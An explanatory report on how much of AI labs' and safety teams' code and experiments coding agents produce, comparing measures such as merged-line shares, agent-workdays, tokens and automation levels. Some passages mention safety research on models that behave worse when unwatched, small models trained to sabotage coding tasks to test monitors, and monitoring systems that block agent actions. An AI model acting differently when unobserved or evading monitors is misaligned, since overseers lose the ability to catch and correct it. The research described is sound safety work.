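# How much of AI safety teams' code and experiments is produced by AI agents

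## What does it mean to say that AI wrote the code or ran the experiment?

AI safety research studies whether AI systems behave as people intend, and how to make them do so. It includes alignment (training models towards the goals people want them to have), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour) and safeguards such as filters and monitors. A safety team is a group that works mainly on any of these, whether inside an AI company or in an independent organisation. Safety teams' research consists largely of experiments on computers, which require code, and since 2025 a growing part of that code has come from coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps towards a goal a person has set. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's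 Codex. Both companies also use agents to develop their next models, and publish figures on how much of the work the agents do.

The share of safety teams' code and experiments that agents produce matters for policy. Some proposals for slowing AI down would forbid companies to use AI systems to develop more capable ones. Safety researchers use the same agents, and common definitions of AI research and development include their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts safety and security research alongside work on capabilities. A ban that followed this definition would also stop safety teams from using agents. The teams would barely notice if agents mostly tidy up their graphs, but if agents build the evaluations and run the experiments, the teams might have to drop much of what they now do.

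A headline such as "AI writes 90% of our code" does not settle which of these is closer to the truth. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies therefore choose what to count, and their choices differ.

### A week on a safety team

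Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is checking. The team writes an evaluation, which consists of a set of test situations and a program that runs the model through them and scores its answers. It also trains a few small models to have the fault, so that it can test the evaluation on known cases. It runs the evaluation on all the models, perhaps dozens of times, changing one thing each time. Then people plot the scores, read some of the transcripts to check that the scores reflect how the models behaved, write up the result, and argue about what to test next.

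AI researchers in other fields work in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interviewed some of them in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they formed hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation.

Coding agents were first used for implementation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough history of this at one company. Until 2023, staff wrote all the code themselves, and for the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots. Agents then began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents also ran the code and delegated hours of work to other agents.

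"AI ran the experiment" can describe a researcher who chose the question, fixed every condition and had an agent write the script, or one who typed a one-sentence request in the evening and had a report by morning. Ordinary use falls between the two. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Those sessions came from users in many occupations, so the finding may not hold for safety research.

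### Counting lines of code

The best-known measure is the AI-written share, the fraction of a specified body of code that comes from AI. The body of code has to be specified because the share can vary greatly depending on which code is counted.

Merged code is code that a team has accepted into a shared codebase, where colleagues use it or a product runs on it. Version-control software records every change to such a codebase, so merged lines are fairly easy to count. One-off code is code that people run but never merge, such as a script that converts one dataset, a command that starts a training run, or a few lines that draw a graph for a meeting. Much of it disappears within days. Safety teams probably write a lot of it, since experiments that find nothing tend not to produce code worth merging.

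The two counts can differ widely. In autumn 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added "on many teams". Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, disputed the figure.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Greenblatt, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the company's merged lines. The estimate was closer to 90% than to 50% when it included every script that had been of any use. These were guesses from public remarks and private conversations, and they are long out of date. They do show that either number could describe the same company in the same month, depending on which code is counted. Anthropic has since made the same distinction, and gives a lower figure for merged lines than for code that includes scripts and experiments.

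To credit a line to AI, a company needs some trace that ties the line to an agent. An agent can sign the changes it submits, so that the version-control record names it as an author. Or the agent's software can log every line it adds, and another program can later look for those lines in the merged code. Both methods go wrong in ordinary use:

- **Edited lines.** An agent writes a function of 40 lines and a researcher changes 6 of them. A count by signature gives the agent all 40, and a count by matching lines gives it 34. If the researcher renames a variable that occurs on every line, strict matching gives the agent none, though the logic is still the agent's. The error can also run the other way: when an agent reformats a file that a person wrote, the record shows the agent as the last to touch every line.
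- **Generated files.** Ordinary software, with no AI in it, produces many files automatically. Take 1,000 merged lines, of which an agent wrote 600, a person wrote 200 and a conventional program produced 200. The AI-written share is 60% of all the lines and 75% of the lines that somebody or some AI composed.
- **Copied text.** Code that a person pastes from a chatbot window usually leaves no trace and counts as human. Shares for the chatbot years are probably too low for this reason. An agent that copies a colleague's old function into a new file may get credit for all of it.

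Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its attribution has gaps and that the lines it does not credit to Claude include automatically generated code. Both lower Claude's measured share of merged code, so Anthropic calls the figure conservative. The footnote does not cover reformatted and copied code, which would raise the share.

The AI-written share also depends on what counts as code, which is especially awkward for safety teams because test situations and training environments are among the main things they make. Redwood Research would leave out code that models produce during reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards), synthetic data (training material made by a model), and training environments that an AI mass-produces by a fixed procedure. It would count an environment that an AI develops the way an employee might. If an agent writes 5,000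 variants of a test for deception, a team could report them as 5,000 files of AI-written code or as one dataset, and the first would give it a higher AI-written share.

### Counting hours, tokens and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) relies mostly on counts of activity. It compares agents with people using agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time. Several agents can run at once, so one researcher can accumulate many agent-workdays in a day. OpenAI reports a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, not that one AI did three days of research in a day. eWeek also reports that the total includes subagents, the agents that other agents start. OpenAI's text states this only for a separate count of how many agents run at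 the same time.

Running time is a poor measure of how much work an agent does. With an agent-workday defined as eight hours of running time, an agent that finishes a person's day of work in ten minutes adds 1/48 of an agent-workday, while one that runs for ten hours overnight without making progress adds 1.25.

OpenAI also sorts its agents' tokens by activity. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The breakdown indicates how agents divide their effort, but it doesn't measure human work. If 2% of the tokens go to planning, people may have done nearly all the planning or hardly any. The number of tokens also doesn't measure an activity's importance. An agent can recommend dropping a line of research in fifty words and then spend a million on debugging.

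Experiments per active experimenter is a simpler ratio, the number of experiments divided by the number of people running them. It rises when agents take over setting up experiments, but also when a company buys more chips. OpenAI notes that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025. The ratio also depends on whether twenty runs that vary one setting count as one experiment or twenty.

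The number of times a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent during a task comes closest to showing who was in charge. Both companies track these interventions. A low count may mean that the agent worked well or that nobody was looking closely.

All the per-person figures depend on who is counted. Unless a figure is marked otherwise, OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure or manage projects.

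### Epoch AI's phases and its automation scale

Hours and lines of code don't show what kind of work the agent did. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to supply that information. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is far too coarse for AI companies, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases.

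On a safety team, *decide* covers choosing a question and deciding whether to continue or stop. *Design* covers planning an experiment, and *build* covers writing the code and making the datasets. *Run* covers training models and running evaluations, including watching for crashes. *Analyse* includes plotting scores and reading transcripts, and *communicate* covers everything from status messages to papers. However, Epoch AI made the list for a whole frontier company, where the run phase also includes maintaining large computer clusters and the service that customers use. Few safety teams do that work, so a company-wide average over the list describes a different mix of work from theirs.

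Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale under the labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The middle column below closely follows Epoch AI's wording, and the safety examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Two researchers read fifty transcripts and argue over whether the model was lying |
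| AL1 | Helps at the margin, with lookups or polishing; the work goes on as before | A researcher writes an interpretability experiment and asks a chatbot for the name of a library function |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent drafts the scoring code for a test of deception and the researcher corrects it line by line |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent builds the test situations one batch at a time; the researcher decides what counts as deception and assembles the evaluation |
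| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | A researcher asks whether a small model acts differently when told it is under test; the agent runs the study and drafts the report, and the researcher adds a missing control |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from end to end, with little or no human involvement | An agent tests every new version of a model, looks into odd scores and writes further tests, and nobody checks |

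Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The border between AL3 and AL4 matters most because it is where a person goes from directing the work to supervising it, and a researcher who checks in every half hour could fall on either side. The top level has also shifted slightly in use. Epoch AI's AL5 allows a little human involvement, while Anthropic's version allows none, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

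OpenAI and Anthropic each use a different half of Epoch AI's work. OpenAI sorts tokens into the six phases but publishes no automation levels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the automation scale for the first of its three indicators, how much of AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家 reports that, for this indicator, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

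The share of tasks at a given level also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. A rater might score "Run the evaluation" as a single AL3, but score the same work as three AL4s and an AL1 if it were split into launching, watching, restarting after crashes and deciding when to stop. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, which is sensible but leaves plenty of room for judgement.

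### One invented week, counted six ways

The week that follows is an illustration. The researcher does not exist, and the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

She works on monitors, which are models that read another model's output and flag sabotage. She wants to know whether a monitor still works against a model that has learned how monitors operate. Agents help her train four small models to sabotage coding tasks and test each under six conditions, for a total of 24 experiments. The last column of the table is her guess at how long each task would have taken her alone.

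| Task | Phase | Level | Her hours | Hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Decide | AL1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick which result to follow up | Decide | AL0 | 2 | 2 |
| Define sabotage, and what counts as catching it | Design | AL1 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan the training of the four models | Design | AL2 | 3 | 4 |
| Write the shared evaluation code | Build | AL3 | 8 | 14 |
| Make and clean the training data | Build | AL4 | 1 | 12 |
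| Write the launch scripts | Build | AL4 | 1 | 10 |
| Train the models and watch the runs | Run | AL4 | 2 | 14 |
| Run the 24 tests | Run | AL3 | 2 | 5 |
| Compute and plot the detection rates | Analyse | AL3 | 3 | 8 |
| Read the transcripts behind odd scores | Analyse | AL2 | 5 | 6 |
| Write up the result | Communicate | AL2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **40** | **90** |

Suppose a researcher merges 1,000 lines of code into her team's evaluation library. An agent wrote 500 of them, and she wrote the rest, mostly scoring rules, where a mistake would spoil the result. The AI-written share of merged code is 50%. If she later reworks 100 of the agent's lines and the company credits those to her, the share falls to 40%.

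**All code.** Agents also wrote 8,500 of the week's 9,000 lines of one-off code, which brings their total to 9,000 of 10,000 lines, or 90%.

**Agent-workdays.** Her agents ran for 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour workdays. She worked five days, so the ratio is 2.4. But one agent spent 56 of those hours watching training runs, much of it overnight, and without that agent the ratio is 1.

The agents used 60% of their tokens for building, 25% for running, 10% for analysis, 4% for the write-up and 1% for deciding and designing. These percentages don't show what share of the week's work AI did.

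She ran 24 experiments, up from 8 in a similar week a year earlier, though her team also has more chips than it had then.

Agents led three of her twelve tasks, so a quarter are at automation level 4 (AL4). Half are at AL3 or above. The AL4 tasks make up 10% of her week when weighted by the hours she put in, and 40% when weighted by the hours they would have taken her without AI.

For judging the effect of a ban on AI improving AI, the hours without AI are the most useful of these numbers, since they approximate the work she would have to do herself if she lost her agents. She guesses at numbers that would turn a 40-hour week into a 90-hour one, so she would probably run fewer experiments. These hours are also the hardest number to get. Logs record lines, tokens and running time, but the hours a task would have taken without AI have to be estimated, unless an experimenter has people do comparable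 tasks with and without it.

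## How much of Anthropic's code and research does Claude produce?

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The company put Claude's share at over 80% of merged lines in May 2026 and over 90% of code contributions in September. Claude's part in research is smaller. By Anthropic's rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, while people closely directed most of the rest. The claims about code date back to a forecast from March 2025 and are not all based on the same measure.

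| Date | Claimed share | Code counted | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 90% within three to six months | Unspecified | Forecast by Dario Amodei |
| September 2025 | 70% to 90% | Code written at Anthropic | Remark by Amodei |
| October 2025 | 90%, "on many teams" | Unspecified | Remark by Amodei |
| October 2025 | Nearer 50% | Merged lines, whole company | Outside estimate |
| January 2026 | 100% | One engineer's own code | Remark by Boris Cherny |
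| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Company measurement |
| Mid-2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments | Estimate by Anthropic's leaders |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions | Securities filing |

### The 90% forecast

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still decide what an app should do and settle its overall design. He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research later took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which was the charitable reading because the forecast looks much worse as a claim about all professional software.

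In September, when the six months were up, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. That range is wide, since people would be writing 30% of the code at one end and 10% at the other. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. He added "on many teams" only when Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, and several news articles left out that qualification.

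Claude's share of the code across a whole company can be much lower than its share on some teams. For example, if ten teams merge equal amounts of code, and Claude writes 90% of it on three teams and 33% on the other seven, its share for the company is about 50%. Redwood Research estimated about the same share for Anthropic at the time, and thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90% of merged lines.

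Redwood's 50% was a guess, but its complaint about how Anthropic handled the number was better founded. An Anthropic employee had also told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood considered plainly false, so both staff and journalists were repeating a figure that nobody had defined. Redwood asked Anthropic to state exactly what it had counted and to publish the share in a system card, the document an AI company issues with a new model to describe its testing. It also pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing fast. Redwood guessed that the share would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

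In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, said that Claude had been writing all of his code for more than two months. By May another Anthropic employee reported that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". But the people who build a coding agent are likely to be among its heaviest users, and a few heavy users can raise a whole company's figure, because a share of lines gives the most weight to whoever merges the most. In a group of ten engineers, for example, one might merge 10,000 lines in a month, all written by Claude, while the other nine merge 500 lines each, 20% of them written by Claude. Claude would then have written 75% of the merged lines, although nine of the ten engineers still wrote most of their code themselves.

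### Over 80% of merged lines

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, supplied much of what Redwood had asked for. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had been publicly giving a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Journalists did not always distinguish the two figures. The Decoder, an AI news site, put over 90% in its headline about the report, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the measured figure.

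The measured figure is probably too low. Anthropic admits to gaps in attribution, and its data on engineers' output also suggest an undercount. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the 2024 output was 100 lines a day, the new output is 800, and if Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, 160 lines a day came from somewhere else. Engineers who now mostly direct and review probably aren't typing more than their entire output of two years earlier. More likely, conventional software generated many of those lines, or Anthropic's tracking missed some of Claude's. If people still typed 100 lines a day and Claude wrote the other 700, its share would be 87.5%. This estimate is rough because it applies a typical engineer's output to a share for the whole company, but it suggests that Claude's real share last spring was nearer 90% than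 80%.

The AI-written share of code can rise even when people write as much as before. If someone writes 100 lines a week and an agent adds 400, the share is 80%. If the agent adds 900, it is 90%. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Redwood's definition would include this code, because employees might have written something like it. For judging a ban, though, it matters that Anthropic's engineers would probably have left most of those errors alone without agents.

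The share also depends on what Anthropic is willing to merge. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still review code, but Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, so there is pressure to leave more of it to Claude.

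### Over 90% of code contributions

In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The statement refers specifically to merged code but gives no number.

Then in October Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public, and stated in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The French IT news site LeMagIT headlined its article *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", but Claude's own code is only part of what Anthropic's engineers write.

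A figure in a securities filing deserves more trust than a remark on a stage, because a company can be liable for misleading investors. However, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a later version of the same filing, carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the SEC, has judged its accuracy or adequacy. A high figure also appeals to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, as the core of the business plan that Anthropic presents to them. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

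It isn't clear whether the 90% for September has the same denominator as the 80% for May. "Code contributions" could mean at least three things:

- **Merged lines.** Anthropic has used the word this way before. In *When AI builds itself*, the chart that goes with its figures on merged lines shows "code contributed per person". On this reading, Claude's share of the same body of code rose over the summer.
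- **All code, including scripts and experiments.** Anthropic's leaders were already putting this share at 90% or more by June, so it may hardly have changed.
- **Submitted changes.** Programmers often call a whole submitted change a contribution, however many lines it has. If Claude writes 60 lines in each of nine changes, and there are ten changes of 100 lines in all, it has contributed to 90% of the changes and written 54% of the lines.

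In the filing, Anthropic puts the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, compared with 8 times for merged code a quarter earlier. If it counted both the same way, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months. That is possible, given new models and engineers who run many agents at once, but the jump could also mean that Anthropic started counting more kinds of code.

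Merged lines fit Anthropic's earlier wording best, and Claude's share of them very likely rose between May and September. But the 80% and 90% figures don't show how much it rose, since they may cover different code and both are lower bounds. If the filing refers to merged lines, Claude's share probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei made his forecast of three to six months. Redwood's 9 to 15 months was much closer.

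### Choosing the next step

In mid-2026, Anthropic said that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained well behind them in choosing goals.

The company tested a small part of this judgement, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, an Anthropic researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had started on a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked each one to propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

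The test favored the models because Anthropic had chosen moments at which the researcher went wrong. In the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model would therefore win roughly 40% of the time on an even mix of good and bad moves, and Anthropic's researchers presumably make good moves more often than bad ones. The judge also knew which path had failed, and nobody tested the models' suggestions. Still, every model faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude is getting better at noticing when a line of work is unproductive. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could run a research project without human direction.

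Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whole coding sessions. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate also depends on which problems staff give Claude. Staff who trust Claude more may give it harder problems, which would lower the rate, or they may have learned which problems to keep for themselves, which would raise it.

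### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development, including the planning and interpretation that a count of lines of code misses. Anthropic collected roughly 15,000 tasks from a sample of 20% of its staff in each week of July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, counting all levels, and froze the tree so that later measurements would use the same categories. One Claude model investigated how staff did the work, and another judged the automation levels.

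Freezing the categories prevents the index from rising merely because staff did more of the kinds of work that agents are good at, or because someone divided an automated job into several smaller ones. But the categories describe only July's work. A kind of work that became common in September might fit none of them, and a kind that had disappeared by July would be missing from any comparison with earlier months. Written records may also give a biased picture of July. Agents leave a record of everything they do, whereas two researchers who settle the direction of a project over lunch may leave none. If so, the index includes too little of the work to which people contribute most.

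By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, IT之家 reported. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks. The word needs some care because a person still supervises and approves AL4 work.

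More than 64% of the work was at exactly AL3 (the share at AL3 or above minus the 26% above AL3), where a person still makes the decisions. This was the usual way of working at Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and it explains how Claude could write about 90% of the code while leading only a quarter of the work. For example, if a researcher specifies an experiment, has Claude write all the code, and then decides what the result means, the task is at AL3 even though AI wrote 100% of the code.

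The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Some of that growth probably reflects real progress. By March, Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than its predecessors. But the index depends on a threshold, so it can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. If a researcher used to step in every twenty minutes and now steps in every two hours, a rater may move the task from AL3 to AL4. Tasks of similar difficulty will tend to cross the threshold at around the same time, so the index could rise quickly for a few months and then slow down as the remaining AL3 work gets harder to hand over.

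Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index, and IT之家 reports the main ones. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August, of which a monitoring system that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. The first system is meant to stop dangerous actions, and neither replaces a colleague who asks whether an experiment had the right control. The researcher who assigned the task still has to check that, and the figures do not show how closely researchers check AL4 tasks in practice.

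### Checking Claude's ratings against the staff's

Since Claude did the rating, Anthropic compared its ratings with those of employees. Claude chose the same level as the employee 59% of the time and was within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of employees chose the same level 35% of the time.

The 35% agreement between employees is perhaps the most important of these numbers. Two people who picked at random among AL2, AL3 and AL4 would agree 33% of the time. Employees don't pick at random, but agreement this low suggests that ratings depend heavily on who gives them. One researcher may feel in charge of an experiment because she approved every step, while her colleague thinks Claude led it because she never rejected a step.

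Claude agrees with employees more often than they agree with one another, but this doesn't show that Claude is the better rater. Suppose 100 employees rate the same task, and 25 say AL2, 50 say AL3 and 25 say AL4. Two of them chosen at random will agree about 37% of the time. A rater who always answers AL3, without looking at the task, will match half of the employees exactly and be within one level of all of them. Claude's 59% exact agreement is higher than this rater's 50%, so Claude may well be picking up real differences between tasks, but how much credit it deserves depends on how the employees' ratings were spread. Its 97% agreement to within one level is even weaker evidence of skill, because most of the work seems to be in the middle of the scale, where it is hard to be wrong by two levels.

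An error of one level can also greatly distort the headline figure, which depends entirely on whether work is rated AL3 or AL4. If 80% of the work were really at AL3 and 15% at AL4, and the judge mistook a fifth of the work at each level for the other, it would correctly place 12% of all work at AL4 and wrongly add another 16%. The total would be 28%, almost double the true share.

If the judge wrongly rated a fifth of all AL3 work as AL4, the AL4 figure for February could have been under 1% only if less than 5% of the work was at AL3 then. Random misrating is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase. The direction of the change is more reliable than the 26% figure, which could be fairly inaccurate.

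Agreement between Claude and the staff shows that Claude uses the scale roughly as employees do, but it cannot reveal a mistake they share. Both may overrate Claude's part in the work, for instance because the records describe the agent's actions in detail and contain little about the thinking that came before. Anthropic cites research showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and those who do might also give AI too much credit for leading a task. Checking whether the ratings are right would require following a sample of tasks from beginning to end and noting who made which decisions.

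Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The public may learn less than these evaluators do. In an early case of outside scrutiny, METR, an independent organisation, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

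## What do OpenAI and Google DeepMind report?

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. By October, its agents were completing, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's September figures don't separate safety teams from the rest of its research organisation. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. That figure covers the whole company, and Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, seems to have published nothing comparable about its own researchers or safety staff.

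### Agent running time at OpenAI

OpenAI calculated the figure of 3.1 by dividing the total running time of its research organisation's agents, measured in eight-hour days, by the number of days its people worked. The ratio was below one before June 2026, so it at least tripled over the summer.

An agent's running time includes wasted hours as well as useful ones. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from 3.1 days of running time per day of human work that agents do about 76% of the research (3.1 of every 4.1 days). Kahn (2026) made a similar mistake in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* when he wrote that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work.

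The ratio also doesn't measure how many researchers agents have replaced. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to know which of the agents' tasks people would otherwise have done and how long those tasks would have taken them, then subtract the time people now spend instructing agents and checking the results. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a piece addressed to businesses, cites the 3.1 figure to support the idea that better models make more work worth doing. If that is true of OpenAI's own research, some agent-workdays went to tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

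An average can also hide large differences between people. If eight of ten researchers ran one agent-workday each and the other two ran 11.5 each, the average would be 3.1.

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the follow-up reported an average running time of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. On average, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The new running-time figure is per researcher and the old one was per day of human work, so they may not be exactly comparable, but running time very probably grew a lot between August and October.

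### What the agents would cost

Researchers vary widely in how much they use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, at least eleven times as much. OpenAI calculated these amounts at API prices, which are what outside developers pay to use its models. Its own costs are presumably lower.

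Median spending was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, then quadrupled between July and late August. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guessed from OpenAI's chart that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model gives people a reason to hand over more work, but if the new model also cost more per token, spending would have risen even without extra work.

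In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper partly written by OpenAI staff, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Despite this growth, the median researcher was still using only about $150 of inference a day in June. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens over the same period, so the increase was not specific to research.

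The Rundown AI reported that the median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000.

The November report also contains a rough estimate of how much agents help the people who use them. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up, in theory, to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. Taken literally, six people with those agents are about as useful as ten without them, so each person with agents is as useful as about 1.7 without. That is much lower than 5.7, the number of agent-workdays per researcher. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have been comparing frontier agents with weaker ones rather than with no agents. Still, the answer is more relevant to a ban on AI improving AI than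 the time agents spend running, because it concerns what a team would lose.

### Code and experiments

OpenAI's researchers are also contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase correlated with Codex use, but growth in OpenAI's computing power could also explain part of it.

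In November, code output seemed to be growing faster than the number of experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's new charts as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubted that eight times as much code meant eight times the productivity.

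Experiments could level off for several reasons even as agents write more code. Researchers may have run out of chips, ideas, or time to interpret results. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and increasingly limit progress, and that computing power may also become a tighter limit. Experiments may also have grown larger, with more conditions in each.

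The average could even fall while the total number of experiments rises. Suppose ten people run ten experiments each, and agents then make it easy for ten colleagues who had run none to run two each. The total goes from 100 to 120, but the number per active experimenter drops from ten to six. A count per staff member would be less affected, because it already includes people who run no experiments.

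### What the agents do all day

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research and found growth in every category between January and August 2026. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably over the period. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

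This fits with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But it isn't strong evidence for that statement, because OpenAI counted only the tokens that agents write, not those they read. An agent that helps to choose a research direction might read hundreds of pages of results and write half a page of advice, so the count would leave out most of its work.

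The Rundown AI reported that people interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The interviewees attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

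OpenAI researchers are using more tokens for technical help and asking their colleagues for less of it. Several teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take their questions to another channel staffed by people. This is some of the clearest evidence in the September post that agents replaced human work, because colleagues used to give this help. A ban on agents would therefore affect infrastructure specialists as well as researchers. The specialists would have to start answering questions again, and some of them have since moved on to other work.

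### How often agents succeed

OpenAI studied a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026 to see whether agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged each outcome and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

Task lengths in these results are based on how long a person would take, so an agent may finish a "four to eight hour task" much faster. Over the last six months of the sample, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of this length.

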